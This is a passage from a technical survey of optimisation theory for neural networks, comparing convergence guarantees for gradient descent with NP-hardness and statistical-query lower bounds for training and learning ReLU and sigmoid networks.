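Wang then shows that gradient descent from almost every starting point never lands exactly on the exceptional set. The proof excludes finitely many step sizes and may require an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers. Residual connections help because, for all but finitely many multiples, adding a multiple of the input to an analytic layer's output makes the layer's matrix of derivatives non-singular almost everywhere.

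The conclusion is that gradient descent with a constant step size reaches a point where ‖∇ℒ‖ ≤ ε, for a tolerance ε fixed in advance. To keep the weights bounded until then, the proof assumes that

∇ℒ(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²

in a ball of radius R around some stationary point θ*, wherever the gradient is larger than ε. Here ρ is a new constant. The assumption limits how far gradient descent can drift away from θ*, and some ρ always satisfies it, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows ρ = R/ε. The required radius is then roughly 4ℒ(θ₀)/ε if the step size is at most half the stability limit and θ* is not too far from the start. With an initial loss of 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 400. The permitted step size is the inverse of a polynomial in such quantities, so a smaller tolerance can require much smaller steps.

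| Result | Network | Inputs | Other main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Klabjan | Smooth, any depth and width | Any finite set | Prescribed step size | Smallest squared gradient at most of order T^(−1/L) |
| Davis and colleagues | ReLU, any depth and width | Any finite set | Bounded weights, shrinking steps | Limit points stationary in the generalised sense, no rate |
| Jentzen and Riekert | ReLU, two layers | Density | Gradient flow, bounded weights, continuous target | Loss tends to that of a stationary point, no rate |
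| Eberle and colleagues | ReLU, two layers | Piecewise polynomial density | Gradient flow, weights do not diverge, piecewise polynomial target | Weights converge to a stationary point, loss at rate 1/t |
| Wang | Analytic, including transformers | Joint density | One block wider than nd | Gradient at most ε |

### Are the remaining stationary points global minima?

Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of volume zero is a global minimum with zero training error. At a stationary point, Jᵀr = 0, where J is again the matrix of output gradients and r is the vector of residuals. Multiplying by J gives JJᵀr = 0, so r must be zero if the Gram matrix JJᵀ is non-singular.

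This does not mean that gradient descent finds a global minimum. Wang points out that training may approach a stationary point in the exceptional set without entering the set. The set's zero volume does little to rule this out, because the perfect fits usually form a set of volume zero too, such as the curve aw = 1 in the earlier example, and training often converges to them.

The loss bound in the theorem has the same gap. If μₜ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at step t, that step reduces the loss by at least a fraction proportional to μₜ/n. Every μₜ is positive, but they may shrink too quickly for the bound to reach zero. For example, if the guaranteed reductions were ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the bound would level off at about 29% of the initial loss. Training error would converge to zero if μₜ stayed above a positive constant, as the proofs for very wide networks show it does.

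The distances between inputs matter here too. Wang and Gu (2025), in *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More, with a Convergence Framework*, use an earlier version of this framework to argue that training can slow down as the distance between the two closest inputs shrinks. They also fine-tuned LLaMA language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on subsets of examples chosen to be far apart. The models reached a given training loss sooner than with random subsets. For the larger model, 10,000 such examples gave about the same scores on two benchmarks as the full set of 20,000. These results are consistent with the theory, but choosing distant examples also changes what the training data contain, so distance may not be the only cause.

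## Can any method train every network on every data set?

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can train every small ReLU network to a global minimum on every data set. The problem is hard even for one neuron with arbitrary labels, and for two neurons when a perfect fit exists. Learning can still be hard when the inputs are Gaussian. The convergence theorems are consistent with these hardness results because they cover wide networks, restrict the data or the target, or reach weaker conclusions.

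A method is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

### The sizes at which training is hard

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, ask whether, given n examples in d dimensions, some two-layer ReLU network of width m with bias terms has a training error of at most γ. A method that always finds the global minimum also answers this question. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, ask for the smallest squared error of a network without bias terms.

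| Width m | Input dimension d | Labels | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | Realizable | Efficient |
| 1 | Unlimited | Arbitrary | NP-hard |
| Fixed, at least 2 | Unlimited | Realizable | NP-hard |
| Fixed | Fixed | Arbitrary | Efficient, about n^(dm) steps |
| Unlimited | Fixed, at least 2 | Arbitrary, target error 0 | NP-hard |
| At least n | Unlimited | Arbitrary, distinct inputs | Efficient |

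A single ReLU neuron is easy to train when the labels are realizable, because each example imposes a linear condition on the weights: w·x = y if y is positive, and w·x ≤ 0 if y is zero. Linear programming finds weights that meet all of these conditions. With arbitrary labels, it may be impossible to meet them all, so training also requires choosing which ones to violate.

If both the width and the dimension are fixed, one can try every activation pattern. A hyperplane can split n points in d dimensions in only about n^d ways, so m neurons have about n^(dm) patterns. For each pattern and each choice of output signs, the loss is a convex function of the weights. Froese and Hertrich credit this algorithm to Arora and colleagues. They prove that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the width, even for two-dimensional inputs, unless P = NP. With four neurons, the exponent of n in the running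 time must grow at least in proportion to d, under a standard assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

An approximate minimum is only partly easier to find. Since it is hard to tell whether zero error is possible, no efficient method can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the minimum. Goel, Klivans and colleagues give a method that gets within ε of the minimum if the weights and labels are bounded. Its running time is polynomial in n and d but contains the factor 2^O(m⁵/ε²), which is about 2¹⁰⁰ for one neuron and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. They also show that the exponent 1/ε² is necessary for one neuron if a new hypothesis about a graph problem holds.

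Choosing the architecture is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find the smallest sufficient number of neurons in a network with two hidden layers.

### Turning a colouring problem into a training set

The proof for two or more neurons builds on a reduction by Vu. It is NP-hard to decide whether we can colour a set of items red and blue so that no triple of items in a given list has only one colour. The reduction turns this question into a training set for two ReLU neurons whose output weights both equal 1. The inputs have one coordinate per item.

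- For each item, one input has a 1 in that item's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Its label is 1.
- For each triple, one input has a 1 in each of the triple's three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Its label is 0.

Write rᵥ and bᵥ for the two neurons' weights on item v. A perfect fit requires σ(rᵥ) + σ(bᵥ) = 1 for every item, so at least one of the two weights is positive. Colour the item red if rᵥ > 0 and blue otherwise. For a triple u, v, w, a perfect fit also requires

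σ(rᵤ + rᵥ + r_w) + σ(bᵤ + bᵥ + b_w) = 0,

so neither sum is positive. If all three items were red, the first sum would be positive, and if all three were blue, the second would be. Every perfect fit therefore gives a valid colouring. Conversely, a valid colouring gives a perfect fit: each neuron gets weight 1 on the items of its own colour and −2 on the others.

Goel, Klivans and colleagues add examples that force the output weights to be positive, so the problem stays hard when training can also choose their signs.

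Vu's reduction still works when the inputs must be well separated. The triples' inputs can be rescaled to length 1 without affecting the reduction, because their labels are 0. Two different triples share at most two items, so no two inputs have an inner product above ⅔. The inputs are therefore δ-separated with δ at least √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, more than half the largest possible value.

Linear independence does help, because solving a system of linear equations then gives a perfect fit that two ReLU neurons can represent.

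### Smooth activations

Training is also NP-hard for sigmoid networks. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete* (2021), Jones proved this for two hidden sigmoidal neurons, and Hush and Šíma proved it for one. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) shows that learning to predict a two-layer sigmoid network's output on new inputs can also be hard. A steep sigmoid resembles a step function, so a sum of several can test whether an input satisfies several linear inequalities at once, and learning such a test is hard under standard assumptions.

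Less is known about smooth activations in low dimension. Froese and Hertrich expect that extending their results to sigmoids would require fundamentally different techniques. The algorithm that tries every activation pattern doesn't work for smooth activations, because a smooth neuron isn't linear on each side of a hyperplane.

Finding an exact solution could be even harder for sigmoids than for ReLU. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) compares training with solving systems of equations and inequalities over the real numbers. For ReLU, the systems contain only polynomials, and an algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists. For the sigmoid, they also contain the exponential function, and it is a long-standing open problem, posed by Tarski, whether any algorithm can decide them. For sine activations, no algorithm can. The difficulty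 comes from requiring an exact solution. If some weights bring the error strictly below the target, a search through all rational weights will eventually find suitable ones, though it may take extremely long.

In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) take into account that computers store numbers with finitely many bits. They prove that training deep networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, when the activation is a polynomial of degree 2 or more, but only NP-complete for ReLU. The full result for polynomials uses an unusual loss function. Polynomial activations can produce much longer numbers than ReLU. Squaring the number 3 in each of 40 layers gives a number with about 1.7 trillion bits, whereas multiplying 1 by 3 in each of 40 ReLU layers gives one with 64.

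The activation z² is smooth because its slope, 2z, is Lipschitz. This result therefore separates ReLU from one smooth activation, in ReLU's favour. Doron-Arad and Mossel leave open how to classify exact tanh and sigmoid. In practice, software rounds these activations to a fixed number of bits, so the network's output and gradient take only polynomial time to compute.

### Benign inputs or benign targets alone

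The other hardness results concern learning, where a method sees examples labelled by a target network and must predict the labels of new inputs. The method may train a larger network than the target. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that learning can remain hard when only the inputs or only the target network is well behaved.

For benign targets, Shamir considers sums of ReLU neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, with each sum clipped between 0 and 1. The number of neurons must grow with the dimension, but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The result covers linearly invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same if an invertible matrix transforms all the inputs. Newton's method is linearly invariant, and so is gradient descent if one first whitens the data, which makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and gives them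 equal variance.

Suppose an invariant method could learn one target h(Wᵀx) for every input distribution. Any other such target has a weight matrix MᵀW for some invertible M. Since (MᵀW)ᵀx = Wᵀ(Mx), learning the other target from inputs x is the same problem as learning the first from inputs Mx. The method could therefore learn every target, which is impossible under an assumption about random logic formulas. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) later removed the restriction to invariant methods, showing that under a hardness assumption, no efficient method succeeds for most random weights and every input distribution.

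For benign inputs, Shamir uses periodic targets. A ReLU network can compute a zigzag wave exactly on any bounded region, and approximate other waves. The simplest case to calculate is a model cos(2πw·x) that learns a target cos(2πv·x) from Gaussian inputs. If w and v have length at least 1, the expected squared error is almost exactly

1 − e^(−2π²‖w − v‖²) − e^(−2π²‖w + v‖²).

The only minima are the perfect fits v and −v, but the loss is extremely flat elsewhere. At distance 1 from v, and far from −v, the gradient has length about 10⁻⁷. If v and a random starting point both have length 2 in high dimension, they are typically about 2.8 apart, and the gradient is of order 10⁻⁶⁷. Any rounding error hides a gradient this small, as with the sine neuron described earlier. Shamir proves a similar result for any periodic target, any trained network and smooth input distributions such as Gaussians.

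### Statistical queries and Gaussian inputs

Periodic targets with many oscillations are unusual, but ordinary small networks can be hard to learn from Gaussian inputs too. The proofs use statistical-query algorithms, which never see individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) and receives its average over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ. A correlational query asks only for an average of the form E[φ(x)y]. Gradient descent on the expected squared loss needs nothing more, because

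∇E[(f(x; θ) − y)²] = 2E[f∇f] − 2E[y∇f],

and the first term does not involve the labels.

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, construct a family of targets that reveal little to such queries. Up to scaling, the simplest member is

|xᵢ + xⱼ| − |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

which is positive when xᵢ and xⱼ have the same sign and negative when they differ. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so this target has four. The general version depends on a set S of s coordinates and has 2ˢ neurons. Changing the sign of any coordinate in S changes the sign of the output.

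If S and T are different sets of the same size, some coordinate is in S but not in T. Changing the sign of that coordinate reverses the target for S and leaves the target for T unchanged. Gaussian inputs are symmetric, so the average product of the two targets is zero. If the targets have mean square 1, a query function φ with mean square at most 1 can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² targets. Zero is a valid answer for all the others, so a single query rules out few candidates.

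In 1,000 dimensions, with s = 10 and 1,024 neurons, the family has about 2.6 × 10²³ members. With τ = 0.0001, each query rules out at most 10⁸ of them, so eliminating nearly all of them takes about 10¹⁵ queries. For targets with k neurons, the general lower bound is d^Ω(log k) queries, unless the answers are accurate to within d^−Ω(log k). This bound requires no unproven assumption, holds for both ReLU and sigmoid targets, and applies to training a network of any polynomial size by gradient descent.

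*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) raises the exponent in the lower bound from log k to k. It also gives an efficient algorithm for targets with positive output weights and up to about √(log d) neurons. The signs matter because the tensor method described earlier finds the target directions from the average E[y(xxᵀ − I)]. This average is a weighted sum of the matrices vⱼvⱼᵀ, whose terms can cancel only if the weights have both signs. If the number of neurons is fixed, *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm for output weights of either sign.

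Other bounds cover every efficient algorithm but depend on cryptographic assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zadik and Zampetakis add a little Gaussian noise to the labels. They prove that any efficient method for predicting even slightly better than a constant would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) requires a second hidden layer but no noise.

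| Result for Gaussian inputs | Target | Methods covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel, Gollakota and colleagues | k ReLU or sigmoid neurons | Correlational queries | None |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | k ReLU neurons, output weights of both signs | Correlational queries | None |
| Li and colleagues | Slightly more than √d ReLU neurons, noisy labels | All efficient methods | Lattice problem is hard |
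| *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* | Two hidden ReLU layers | All efficient methods | Learning with rounding is hard |

The statistical-query bounds apply to a target hidden in a large family. They don't cover a single known target, since one could design a network around it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) therefore studies standard ReLU networks on a fixed target, the product of a given set of ±1 coordinates. Gradient descent with added noise fails to learn this target when the set is large enough, both for one hidden layer with a loss linear in the output and for a single neuron with the squared loss.

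### How the convergence theorems remain true

Very wide networks avoid the hardness of fitting. The inputs in the colouring example are well separated, so the theorem of Du and colleagues applies. A wide enough network fits the labels whether or not a valid colouring exists, so a successful fit does not show that one does. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and a ReLU output is NP-hard to train, but it also gives an efficient randomised algorithm for n neurons and n examples. Width does not remove the hardness of learning, since a wide network can fit examples of the sign-pattern targets above and still predict poorly on new inputs.

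Dana et al. and Chatterjee prove their guarantees for small networks by assuming that the inputs are nearly orthogonal or linearly independent. As shown above, linear algebra is enough to fit such data, so these results do not solve an NP-hard problem.

Theorems that assume random inputs also restrict the target network. Zhang and colleagues, for example, require linearly independent target vectors and a starting point close to the target. The hard families violate the first condition, because the sign-pattern targets have 2ˢ neurons in a space of s dimensions, and Diakonikolas and colleagues hide 2k neurons in a random plane. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) notes that no earlier lower bound for a specific input distribution holds for non-degenerate weights.

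Mu and Klabjan need no condition on the data because they prove convergence only to a stationary point, whereas NP-hardness applies to finding the global minimum. A stationary point can have a much larger error than the global minimum. With the flat cosine loss, the gradient at the start is already below almost any tolerance, but the error is about twice that of a model that always outputs zero.

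Gopalani and Mukherjee's theorem guarantees that training reaches a global minimum of the regularised loss on any data. At their threshold, the penalty often makes the loss convex, which makes the problem easy. A much weaker penalty brings the regularised minimum close to the unregularised one, at least if weights of moderate size fit the data well, but the constants hidden in the rate must then grow faster than any polynomial on some data sets, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised solutions. The theorem also assumes that the initial weights come from a distribution close to the Gibbs measure, and drawing such weights may be as hard as training the network.

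Froese and Hertrich mention a related result for ReLU networks by Pilanci and Ergen, who turn regularised training into a convex problem. Their method is efficient in any fixed dimension, but may need as many neurons as training examples.

### Does stochastic gradient descent escape the lower bounds?

Gopalani and Mukherjee state that lower bounds such as those of Goel, Gollakota and colleagues do not apply to their theorem, because SGD is not a statistical-query algorithm. This is formally correct, since SGD uses individual examples, and Goel, Gollakota and colleagues make the same point. They cite a proof by Abbe and Sandon that SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so an unconditional lower bound for SGD would prove P ≠ NP.

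But this power depends on the batch size b and on the rounding error ρ in the gradient. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if b < 1/(8ρ). If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. With ρ = 0.001, the first condition allows batches of up to 124 examples, while the second requires well over a million. The imitation also relies on specially designed networks and initial weights, so the result does not show that ordinary training has this power.

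The proof by Gopalani and Mukherjee doesn't use this extra power either, because it replaces SGD with the full gradient plus Gaussian noise. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues note that their bounds cover such noisy gradient methods when the gradient is an average over the input distribution. On a finite training set, the full gradient can carry more information than statistical queries, but only if the rounding error is small compared with the accuracy of the sample average.

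A better reason why the two results are compatible is that the lower bounds concern prediction error on new inputs, while the theorem concerns the regularised training loss, which can be at its minimum even if the network predicts badly. At the published threshold, a wide sigmoid network with balanced output weights and unit-length inputs is almost a linear function. The sign-pattern targets with s ≥ 2 are uncorrelated with every linear function, so on a large sample SGD could reach the regularised minimum and the network would still predict little better than a constant.
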